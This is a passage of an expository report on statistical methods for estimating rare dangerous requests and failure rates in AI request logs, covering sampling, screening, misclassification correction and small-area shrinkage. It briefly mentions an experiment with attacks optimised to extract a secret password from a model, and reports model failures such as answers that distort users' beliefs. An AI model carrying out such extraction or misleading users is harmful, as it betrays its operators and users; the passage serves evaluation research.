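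*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies a problem that matters more for rare requests. The test has to include the kinds of request that will score highest in deployment, even if the test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. If such a kind is common enough to occur in deployment but too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other requests, and the forecast can be much too low.

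They found this with real users' messages from WildChat. For messages marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast from 250 messages was about 60 times too low for a set only about eight times as large (2,050 messages).

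The invented log would have the same problem, because a sample of 1,000 medicine conversations would probably contain no overdose report. Even if the ordinary medicine questions lay on a perfectly straight line, extending it would not show how the model handles emergencies.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its worst failures become predictable. They repeatedly split a large set of requests into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and penalise the model for the error in forecasting the deployment's worst failures from the test. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic WildChat messages,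 a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2. But the training sets contained the same kinds of attack as the final test, so a developer using this method would already need examples of the rare danger, or of something much like it.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate small probabilities in stages, without extending a line. For example, they might find the severity that a tenth of prompts exceed, generate variations of those prompts that also exceed it, and then find the severity that a tenth of the variations exceed. Three such stages reach behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models gave extremely long answers. However, they generate the prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens (the pieces of text that models process),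 and they warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a single request. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which often gives harmful ones, and corrects for how much less likely the real model is to produce each one. A developer could use it to measure a failure rate of one in 10,000 on an overdose report with far fewer sampled answers, but would first need an overdose report to test.

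### Planting rare requests in the log

A large sample is of little use if the summary omits the rare requests in it. A developer can measure this loss with a seeding test, by planting known rare requests in a copy of the log, running the full summary process on it, and counting how many kinds appear in the result. Tamkin and colleagues did something similar with Clio, but their invented categories averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each. A test for rare requests would plant 5, 20, 50 or 100 of each kind.

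The planted requests should vary in language and phrasing, and they should come from separate accounts, because some minimum counts apply to accounts. The developer should run the summary several times, since clusters change from run to run, and should decide beforehand what counts as success. For planning training data, a sensible standard would be whether someone who saw only the finished list would think to write an example of the planted kind.

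For some steps, the developer can calculate how often a planted category should pass. With the noise and threshold used earlier to illustrate SHIP's discovery step, a category of 40 requests would pass about 7% of the time, one of 60 about two thirds of the time, and one of 80 almost always. If a planted category of 80 requests kept disappearing, the cause would have to be something other than the noise and threshold, such as a model labeling overdose requests as "dosage".

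The rule of three also applies to the results. If the developer plants 20 kinds of request and the summary preserves all of them, the 95% lower limit on the share it preserves is 86%, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. To show that it preserves at least 95%, the developer would need to plant about 60 kinds and lose none. Planting new kinds of misbehaviour ten times each could similarly test Williams and colleagues' assumption about their audit.

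Software engineers have used planted bugs to estimate how many real ones remain, and a developer could do the same by planting requests in a log. Suppose 5 of 20 planted kinds of emergency appear in the summary, along with 3 real kinds that nobody planted. If a quarter of the real kinds also appeared, the log contains about 12, and the summary is missing 9 of them. This assumes that real emergencies are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful. A frightened parent might type only "he ate my pills", while a model asked to write an overdose report will probably name the drug, the dose and the child's age.

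## Sampling and screening to find rare requests

Reading requests at random is a slow way to find 20 conversations in a million. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they study an uncommon illness or a small minority, and *Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986) reviews their methods for spending less effort on people outside the group. Most of these methods would require access to individual conversations, not just a finished list of categories, so only authorised staff or a model working on their behalf could use them on a request log.

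To estimate how common overdose reports are, a developer needs a representative sample of the whole log. If the developer only wants to find a few real reports, perhaps to check synthetic examples against, it is enough to search where they are most likely to appear.

### Reading more from some categories

In stratified sampling, researchers divide the population into groups called strata and draw a separate sample from each. In the invented log, the 50,000 conversations in the medicines category could form one stratum and the other 950,000 a second. Under proportional allocation, each stratum's share of the sample equals its share of the population. A sample of 10,000 would then include 500 medicine conversations and, on average, 0.2 overdose reports, the same as in a simple random sample.

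Suppose the developer instead takes all 10,000 from medicines. That is a fifth of the stratum, so each of the 20 reports has an 80% chance of being missed, and the developer finds four on average. The chance of missing all 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1%, compared with 82% for a sample of 10,000 from the whole log.

Such a sample greatly exaggerates how common overdoses are, so the developer has to weight the results:

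overall rate = Σ (stratum's share of the log × rate in that stratum's sample)

Four reports in 10,000 medicine conversations is a rate of 400 per million. Medicine conversations make up 5% of the log, so if there are no reports elsewhere, the overall rate is 20 per million.

To check whether there are reports elsewhere, the developer has to sample there too. Neyman allocation, which takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate for a fixed number of conversations, if they all cost the same to read:

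sample size in a stratum ∝ stratum size × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the rate in that stratum, and the square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome. A stratum gets more of the sample if it is large or if its conversations differ more from each other. The table shows what happens if some of the 20 overdose reports are outside the medicines stratum.

| Reports in medicines | Reports elsewhere | Share of sample from medicines | Variance relative to proportional allocation |
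|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 19 | 1 | 50% | 19% |
| 16 | 4 | 31% | 40% |
| 10 | 10 | 19% | 72% |

Moving a single report out of medicines nearly quadruples the variance and puts half the sample outside that category. Kalton and Anderson show a similar effect for a group that makes up 5% of a population and 20% of one stratum. If that stratum contains the whole group, Neyman allocation cuts the variance to 25% of what proportional allocation gives. If it contains four fifths of the group, the variance falls only to 68%. They conclude that sampling a stratum more heavily is worthwhile only when the rare group is common in that stratum and the stratum contains a substantial proportion of the group.

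A developer who just wants examples should still read only medicine conversations. If 16 of the reports are in medicine conversations and 4 are elsewhere, 10,000 medicine conversations would contain about three reports on average, compared with one in a sample drawn under Neyman allocation.

In practice, nobody knows how many overdose reports are outside the medicines category, and it is very hard to find out. Suppose the developer reads 5,000 conversations from the other categories and finds no overdose reports. By the rule of three, there could still be up to 570 in those categories. A single report in the sample would count as 190 in the weighted estimate, because the developer read only one in 190 of these conversations.

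The method also requires someone to have thought of the right stratum. An overdose report fits under medicines, but one that comes up during a request for help with an email may be filed under writing. A danger that nobody has imagined has no obvious category to sample more heavily. Kalton and Anderson add that researchers usually choose their strata from old data, such as the last census, and gain less than they expected if the rare group has since moved. A log can change much faster than a population. If a dangerous challenge spreads among teenagers this month, last month's data may lead researchers to oversample the wrong categories.

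### Screening first and reading second

Two-phase sampling uses a cheap, imperfect test to decide who should get an expensive one. In one survey that Kalton and Anderson describe, researchers took a medical questionnaire to homes in a rural American county, and a neurologist then examined the people whose answers suggested a disorder. For a request log, the cheap test could be a small classifier, and the expensive one could be a careful reading by a person or a stronger model.

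Two numbers describe the classifier. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the invented log divides like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overdose reports | 18 | 2 |
| Other conversations | 10,000 | 989,980 |

The developer still reads about 10,000 conversations but finds 18 of the 20 reports, compared with an average of 0.2 from the whole log or four from medicines.

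The price is a great many false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is the positive predictive value, for which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula:

correct flags ÷ all flags = (sensitivity × p) ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

With p at 20 per million, only 0.18% of flags are correct, or about one in 560. People who read hundreds of harmless conversations for every real emergency may well start to skim. A stronger model could check the flags first. With 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity on the flagged conversations, it would leave people about 100 false alarms and 17 real reports. But the second model might make many of the same mistakes as the first. For example, a joke about overdosing on reality television could fool both.

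Screening also works well with strata. If the developer runs the classifier only on the medicines category, it flags about 518 conversations, and one in 29 is a real report. That is a manageable number to read, but screening only this category misses any reports in the others.

Kalton and Anderson cite a rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming that the second test should cost at least six times as much as the first, and preferably 40 times or more. Screening logs easily meets this condition if a model does the first reading and people do the second. Clio's estimated cost is about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour and needs a minute per conversation costs 50 cents, about 1,000 times as much.

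Missed cases are a more serious problem than false alarms. Kalton and Anderson warn that when the unflagged group is large, even a tiny share of misses can amount to much of the rare population. If one in 10,000 unflagged conversations were an overdose report, the classifier would have missed 99 reports and found 18. Misses are also hard to find by reading unflagged conversations. If two reports were missed among 990,000 unflagged conversations, a random sample of 10,000 would contain neither 98% of the time.

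The developer therefore has to measure sensitivity on known cases. A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate. If the classifier catches 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 68% to 99%. Known cases may also be easier to detect than average, because somebody has already found them.

One remedy is to loosen the screen. Kalton and Anderson describe a study of children's hearing that used a lower threshold for hearing loss in the home test than in the laboratory test that followed. If a developer lowered the classifier's cut-off until it had 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the classifier would flag about 50,000 conversations and probably miss none of the 20 reports. A reviewer can also read all the high-scoring conversations, a tenth of those with middling scores and a few of the rest, then weight the results as in any stratified sample.

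### Correcting the count for the classifier's mistakes

It is tempting to skip the reading when the aim is only to estimate prevalence. The number of flags is far too high, but a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 can correct it. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula by splitting the flags into correct ones and false alarms:

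flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented log, the flagged share is 1.00178%. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate leaves 0.00178%, and dividing that by 0.89 gives the true rate of 0.002%, or 20 per million.

However, the developer has to know the specificity almost perfectly. The flagged share is the same in every row of this table, and only the developer's estimate of specificity differs:

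| Estimated specificity | Corrected prevalence, per million |
|---:|---:|
| 98.9% | −1,105 |
| 99.0% | 20 |
| 99.1% | 1,142 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity makes the estimate either impossible or 57 times too high. False alarms outnumber real cases by more than 500 to one, so the estimate is a small difference between two much larger numbers. To get within 10 per million of the true rate with 95% confidence, the developer would have to measure specificity on about 480 million ordinary conversations, 480 times as many as the whole log contains.

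Chance adds to the problem, because the number of false alarms varies from one log to the next. Edwards and colleagues give the standard error when sensitivity and specificity are known exactly:

√(flagged share × (1 − flagged share) ÷ n) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a log of a million conversations, this is 112 per million, more than five times the prevalence the developer is trying to estimate.

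The same thing happens in medicine with much more common conditions. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. By their formula, about four fifths of the estimate's variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, which they estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

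Researchers now apply the correction to models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity is barely above 1, which means the grader does little better than chance. Even a good grader can give useless estimates of something very rare. In the overdose example, the sum is 1.89, well above 1, and the problem comes entirely from false alarms.

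Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI recommendation systems, had only three labelled examples for estimating specificity on one dataset, where three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model to match similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever false alarms alone could account for all the matches. This is reasonable for comments on papers, but a developer who did the same when estimating the rate of overdoses could mistake a noisy measurement for evidence that they never happen.

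No correction is possible if the screen flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automatic quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 test conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the model that scored them wrote 125 notes about a suspected bug, and 114 of these concerned the contents of the cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But the model could score conversations only on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it put 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The pass-or-fail verdict did not depend on these scores. A model that recognises an emergency may therefore be of no help if it has no category for emergencies, or if assigning that category triggers no action.

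Reading the flagged conversations is much safer. Eighteen confirmed reports divided by a sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 20, and specificity no longer enters the calculation. If sensitivity could be anywhere from 68% to 99%, the estimate for this log would range from 18 to 26, which is far better than a range that includes −1,105. A developer who could read only a random tenth of the flagged conversations would find about two reports on average, and none 15% of the time.

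### Searching around a known case

Rare things often occur close together, so adaptive cluster sampling searches near the ones already found. Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, illustrates the method on a map of 400 squares, some of which contain objects such as animals or mineral deposits. Researchers start with a random sample of 10 squares. Whenever a square contains an object, they add the squares next to it, and they continue until they stop finding more. In this example, the sample grows to 45 squares.

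An ordinary average of those 45 squares would be biased because the search adds squares near the objects. Thompson gives several unbiased alternatives. One replaces the count in each original square with the average count for its connected group of occupied squares, then averages over the original sample. Another divides each group's total by the probability that the original sample would hit that group.

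Adaptive sampling was 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as a simple random sample of the same expected size on a map where only nine squares contained anything and two of those contained more than 80 objects each. It did worse on a different map, where Thompson recorded only whether each square was occupied. On that map, the better of the two estimators did not match random sampling until the initial sample included about 50 of the 400 squares.

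Overdose reports are closer to the second map, because each conversation either is a report or isn't. A conversation's neighbours in a log could be those with similar embeddings. Suppose the 20 reports are similar enough to form one connected group. About 82% of initial samples of 10,000 would contain no report, so the search would never start and the estimate would be zero. The other 18% would lead to all 20 reports, and dividing 20 by the probability of hitting the group would give an estimate of 110 per million. Across many samples, the estimates would average to the true rate of 20 per million, but no single sample would give that figure.

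The method is more useful for collecting examples. A developer who had already confirmed 18 reports could search for similar conversations, and might find the two that the classifier missed. The search can start from a single report, even an invented one written by a pharmacist. The seeding test also uses invented reports, but it hides them in the log instead of using them to find real ones.

Thompson requires neighbours to be mutual: if A is a neighbour of B, B must be a neighbour of A. A fixed cut-off for similarity guarantees this, but a search for the 100 most similar conversations doesn't. The requirement matters only for estimating prevalence, not for finding cases. *Two-stage sequential sampling* (2005) points out that the method also wastes effort on edge units, the empty squares around each group. In a log, these would be the many ordinary questions about dosage that resemble an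 overdose report.

### Other methods from survey research

Kalton (2009), in *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys*, covers several further methods for groups whose members researchers can't identify in advance, and Kalton and Anderson discuss others. Some suit a log better than others:

| Method | In a survey | In a request log |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple frames | Combine partial lists, such as hospital records, with a general sample | Useful: combine complaints, poor ratings and classifier flags with a random sample |
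| Multi-purpose surveys | Ask about several rare traits at once | Useful: one model can check each conversation for several dangers |
| Accumulating cases | Pool cases from repeated surveys | Useful if privacy rules let the developer keep them |
| Panel surveys | Return to the same people | Possible by following accounts, at a cost to privacy |
| Multiplicity sampling | Ask people about their relatives too | Little use, since users rarely know about other people's conversations |
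| Snowballing | Ask members of the group to name others | Little use for overdoses, but possible for linked accounts that misuse the system |
| Batch testing | Mix water from several homes and test it once | Little use, since a model's cost depends on how much text it reads |

Multiple frames are probably the most promising method. Kalton and Anderson describe a study of deaf people in Washington in the 1960s. Researchers compiled the fullest list they could from schools, agencies and organisations for the deaf, then took a general sample of one in 120 to see whom the list had missed. A developer could likewise collect suspected emergencies from complaints, safety classifiers and reports by outside experts. If a conversation appeared on two lists, the developer would need to count it only under the first or give it less weight.

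The random sample is still necessary because the lists depend on someone having noticed a problem. A person who followed bad advice about an overdose may have died or be too ill to report it.

Checking for many dangers at once also raises the number of false alarms. A classifier that looks for 20 kinds of emergency, with 99% specificity for each and unrelated errors, will flag about 18% of ordinary conversations at least once. Collecting cases of one danger from several logs avoids this problem. Twelve logs like the invented one would contain 240 overdose reports, enough to measure sensitivity reasonably well, provided the definition of a report stayed the same.

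### Published prevalence figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of serious conversation. Each has two denominators, the users who were active in a given week and all messages:

| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
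| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The percentages for users are higher because a user is counted after one such message in a week, however many ordinary messages they send. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The user figure covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, 0.05% of messages would be 1.3 million a day. That percentage is 25 times the rate of overdose reports in the invented log, so a danger can be much easier to find than an overdose report and still be very rare.

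OpenAI says these initial estimates may change materially, and it gives no sample sizes, error rates or confidence intervals for them. It also says that because these events are so rare, a system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000 ordinary messages and nobody corrected for this, false alarms alone would produce the 0.01% estimate for psychosis and mania.

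OpenAI also trains its models with a detailed guide to each of these subjects, which it calls a taxonomy. Each guide describes what such conversations look like and how a model should and should not respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. Because these taxonomies start from a danger and not from what users ask most often, they can cover a request however rare it is. OpenAI estimates that its update to GPT-5 cut the share of inadequate responses by 65–80% in the three areas. It measures such changes both in real traffic and by testing models on conversations it selects because they are likely to go wrong.

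Sharma and colleagues used a two-phase design. They drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233.

The model rated 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1,140, as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health and wellness had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion. The figure was below 1% for software development,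 which made up about 40% of all conversations.

The confidence intervals in the study are narrow, but they account only for sampling error, not for relevant conversations that the screening removed. To test the screening, Sharma and colleagues ran both models on 5,000 conversations for which users had given feedback. Haiku removed 11.7% of the conversations that Opus rated as having moderate or severe potential for distortion. This share could be different in real traffic, because Haiku kept 22% of the feedback conversations but only 7% of the random sample.

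False alarms could matter more, because if Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for distorted beliefs to 1% of the conversations it read, these errors would account for about 1,100 of the 1,140 severe ratings. The comparison with human ratings covered only 50 conversations, too few to rule out such an error rate. Opus matched the human's level exactly in 74% of them and was within one level in 96%. Screening still helps a great deal, because without it the same error rate would have produced about 15,000 false severe ratings.

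### Worsening mood as a signal

Classifiers for overdoses, psychosis or distorted beliefs only work if someone has named the danger first. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search at OpenAI that can start without a named danger. Models search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood has got worse. They then check whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change, and group the problems they find into themes.

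Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates. If 0.5% of other conversations contained a violation, a reviewer would find violations in about 10 of every 1,000 conversations with worsening mood, compared with 5 of every 1,000 others.

This is a modest improvement compared with the invented log, where the chance of an overdose report rises 20-fold if a conversation is about medicines and 90-fold if the classifier flags it. Mood is also not a very good stratum. If it worsened in a tenth of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, more than four fifths of violations would still be in the other nine tenths. Neyman allocation would then reduce the variance of the estimated violation rate by only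 about 1%.

The signal is valuable because it can find failures that a developer would be unlikely to have a category for in advance. One user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and repeatedly said there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. Another user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and the macro deleted entire rows. ChatGPT's misunderstanding became clear only when the user complained.

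But users like some of the most harmful answers. In a separate analysis of user feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average. A search for worsening mood would tend to miss these conversations. It could also miss one in which the model wrongly reassures a parent about swallowed tablets and the parent thanks it.

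## Estimating failure rates in categories with little data

A developer may grade answers from hundreds of task categories and still have very few from some of them. If reviewers grade 400 answers in one category and find two serious failures, the observed rate is 0.5%, but one failure more or fewer would have made it 0.75% or 0.25%. Statistical agencies have the same problem with places where a national survey reached only a few people. They use small-area estimation, which estimates the rate in a group with little data by also using data from other groups.

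### From counties to task categories

Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, explain that agencies usually design a survey to be accurate for a large area, such as a state, and can't afford to make it accurate for every county. The agencies therefore combine each county's survey figure with a prediction from a model.

The US Census Bureau's *2010 - 2024 County-Level Estimation Details* (2025) describes how the Bureau estimates poverty in 3,141 counties. It fits a regression to the survey results, using tax returns, food-assistance records, population figures and an earlier census to predict how many people in each county are poor. The final estimate is a weighted average of the survey figure and the prediction, with more weight on the prediction where the survey figure is less reliable.

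The same method can be applied to an AI system's answers:

| Poverty statistics | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| County | Task category |
| One household's survey answer | One graded answer from the model |
| Share of residents who are poor | Share of answers that are serious failures |
| Tax and food-assistance records | Features of the category, such as how often a classifier flags its conversations as urgent |

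### The Fay–Herriot model

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published the standard model in 1979, to estimate incomes in places with fewer than 1,000 people. It consists of two equations:

direct rate = true rate + sampling error

true rate = predicted rate + category effect

The direct rate is the share of graded answers in the category that failed. It differs from the true rate because reviewers graded only some of the answers, and the variance of that error is the sampling variance. The predicted rate comes from a regression fitted to all the categories. The category effect is the gap between a category's true rate and its prediction, and the variance of these gaps across categories is the model variance. The model treats both the errors and the gaps as normally distributed. The estimate is then

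estimate = γ × direct rate + (1 − γ) × predicted rate

γ = model variance ÷ (model variance + sampling variance)

The weight γ is close to 1 when a category has plenty of data and close to 0 when it has little. Statisticians call the pull towards the prediction "shrinkage".

Suppose the regression predicts a failure rate of 0.1% for the category with two failures in 400 answers, and true rates typically differ from their predictions by 0.1 percentage points (the square root of the model variance). The sampling variance of a share p among n answers is p(1 − p)/n, so the standard error here is √(0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 400), or 0.353 percentage points. Then

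γ = 0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 0.353²) ≈ 0.07

estimate ≈ 0.07 × 0.5% + 0.93 × 0.1% ≈ 0.13%

The two failures raise the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.13%. If reviewers had found 200 failures in 40,000 answers, γ would be 0.89 and the estimate would be 0.46%.

Analysts can do all this without reading any conversations. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that models of this type need only aggregate information about each area. They would therefore suit a developer who restricts access to the log.

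### When the variance comes from the failures

The example has a flaw that matters a great deal for rare failures. It calculates the sampling variance from the category's own failures, so a category with more failures seems to have a noisier rate and gets a smaller γ. A developer could use the predicted rate of 0.1% to calculate the variance instead. The standard error would be 0.158 percentage points and γ would be 0.29 for every category with 400 graded answers. The table compares the two:

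| Failures in 400 answers | Direct rate | Estimate, variance from own failures | Estimate, variance from predicted rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.13% | 0.21% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 0.13% | 0.36% |
| 8 | 2.0% | 0.14% | 0.64% |

In the third column, the estimate hardly changes with the number of failures. Even 40 failures in 400 answers would give 0.14%. Statisticians know that variances estimated from small samples are unreliable, and Datta and Ghosh note that analysts use smoothed variances in practice. A developer who applied the textbook formula with unsmoothed variances could miss a disastrous failure rate.

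The first row shows the opposite error. With no failures, the calculated variance is zero, γ is 1, and the formula gives an estimated failure rate of zero. *A Two-Stage Bayesian Small Area Estimation Approach for Proportions* (2023) notes that direct estimates are often zero or one when data are sparse. If a county's sample contains no poor children, the Census Bureau's rule is to give the prediction a weight of 1 and the survey figure a weight of 0.

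The Bureau also leaves counties with no reported poverty out of the regression, because the regression uses logarithms and zero has none. Slud's *Assessing Fit of SAIPE Models to Census and CPS County Child-Poverty Rates* reports that an earlier version also left out sampled counties where the survey found no poor children. Leaving out zeros would be a serious mistake when failures are rare. If every category had a true failure rate of 0.1% and 400 graded answers, 67% of categories would have no observed failures. The rest would have an average observed rate of 0.30%, so a regression fitted only to them would predict three times the true rate.

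Another method is to add a small amount of invented data. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) does this for 12 of 300 small areas that had no usable variance, giving each a "phantom" cluster of households with the same prevalence as the larger region around it. *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* (2026) automates a correction for users who lack the time or expertise to model variances, and shows with data on malnourished children in Zambia that the correction can change the substantive conclusions.

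### Better on average, worse for the dangerous category

Shrinkage became popular because of a surprising theorem. Datta and Ghosh recount that in 1956 the statistician Charles Stein showed how to estimate the means of three or more groups with a smaller total squared error than their ordinary averages give. The error for any one group can still increase.

Suppose a developer has 200 categories with 400 graded answers in each. In 199 of them, true failure rates average 0.1% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The last has a failure rate of 1%, and nothing in the regression marks it out. With γ at 0.29, the typical (root mean squared) errors in percentage points are:

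| | Direct rate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 199 ordinary categories | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| The dangerous category | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The estimate for the dangerous category averages 0.36%, about a third of its true rate, but the average squared error over all 200 categories still falls by 64%. Someone who judged the method only by its average error would miss this underestimate.

Shrinkage does not change the order of categories that have equal sample sizes and equal predictions, so the dangerous category would still tend to rank near the top. It is easier to miss when its sample is small. With only 50 graded answers, a category with a 1% failure rate has a 61% chance of showing no failures, and its estimate would then be just under 0.1%, the same as an ordinary category's.

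Estimating a category's failure rate without using data from the other categories can also mislead. A category with one failure in 20 answers has a direct rate of 5%, and one with 20 failures in 2,000 has a direct rate of 1%. The first rate is higher but could easily be due to chance. Shrinking both rates towards 0.1% gives 0.20% and 0.70%, which correctly ranks the second category as worse.

*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) found this benefit in simulated drug trials where the drug did not work in one subgroup. The standard method identified that subgroup as the worst in 51% of runs, while one shrinkage method did so in 65%. Shrinkage can therefore help a developer decide which category to investigate first, even when it badly understates how dangerous that category is. The standard method's 95% intervals contained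 the truth 95% of the time for the subgroup where the drug failed, but only 81% of the time for whichever subgroup looked worst, because the worst-looking result in a long list is usually there partly by chance.

### Models for counts

A normal distribution describes rare failures poorly. With a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, it implies that 16% of categories have negative failure rates. A beta-binomial model avoids this by drawing each category's true rate from a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1. It then treats the number of failures as a binomial count. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses such a model to stabilize the results of tasks with few questions.

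A beta distribution with the mean and standard deviation above works as if reviewers had already graded 998 answers and found one failure:

estimate = (failures + 1) ÷ (graded answers + 998)

For two failures in 400 answers, the count model estimates a failure rate of 3/1,398, or 0.21%, which matches Fay–Herriot with the better variance. It also gives a sensible uncertainty range for each estimate, even when there are no failures.

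That range relies heavily on data from the other categories. With no failures in 400 answers, the model's 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.21%, compared with 0.75% from the rule of three, which uses only the category's own data. With no failures in ten answers, the model's limit is 0.30%, while the limit from those ten answers alone is 26%. A developer should report both limits to show how much the other categories' data lowers the limit.

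Changing the assumed distribution can stop the model from pulling a real outlier's estimate too far toward the average. *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (2015) lets a small proportion of areas lie much further from their predictions than the rest. A version for failure counts might assume that 99% of categories follow the beta distribution above and 1% come from a dangerous group with an average failure rate of 2%. Two failures in 400 would still give an estimate of about 0.22%. Eight failures would give 1.9% instead of 0.64%, because under this model the category would probably belong to the dangerous group. Four failures would give only 0.45%, so the mixture helps most when the evidence is already fairly strong. The developer has to choose the size and failure rate of the dangerous group, and there may be too few such categories to estimate either from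 data.

### Predictors that carry information about risk

In the first worked example, the prediction had 93% of the weight, so improving it matters more than improving the weights. If the regression had predicted 0.8% for that category, the same two failures would have given an estimate of 0.78% instead of 0.13%.

A category's topic and size alone give a regression little basis for predicting a high failure rate for emergencies. A doctor's rating of the harm a bad answer could do would not be enough by itself either, since a model may answer dangerous questions well. More useful predictors might be the failure rate of an earlier model, the share of conversations that a classifier flags as urgent, or another model's grades for the answers.

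In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested how much predictors help. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task from five benchmarks with known answers. In each of 100 trials, they used a tenth of the 9,324 questions, or about 27 per type, and compared the estimates with phi-4's accuracy on the full set. Their best predictor was the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly.

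They could use it in two places. Within a type, it corrects for a sample that happens to contain unusually hard or easy questions. Across types, it goes into the Fay–Herriot regression. These are the typical errors, in percentage points:

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---:|
| Direct rate | 8.2 |
| Direct rate, corrected within each type | 7.4 |
| Fay–Herriot with the predictor in the regression | 6.7 |
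| Both | 6.1 |
| Both, borrowing more from types in the same benchmark | 5.9 |

Without a predictor, Fay–Herriot barely improved on the direct rate. The largest gains generally came from adding the predictor to the regression. How well a predictor works on single questions does not determine how well it works in the regression. For example, the answers of two older models were almost equally correlated with phi-4's (0.31 and 0.33), but one reduced the Fay–Herriot error to 7.8 points and the other to 7.2.

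The last row of the table shows an improvement, but borrowing from neighbouring categories in a taxonomy can mislead when those categories fail at different rates. A topic taxonomy would put overdoses next to ordinary questions about dosage, so the estimated failure rate for overdoses would borrow most from those questions and come out too low. Grouping by urgency would give overdoses better neighbours, such as chest pains and allergic reactions.

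### Reporting the chance that a rate is too high

A single estimate does not show how uncertain it is. In *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) criticise safety rules that compare such estimates with a fixed limit. They question whether, under a limit of 25%, a result of 24.9% is harmless and one of 25.1% is risky. They argue for criteria based on probabilities instead.

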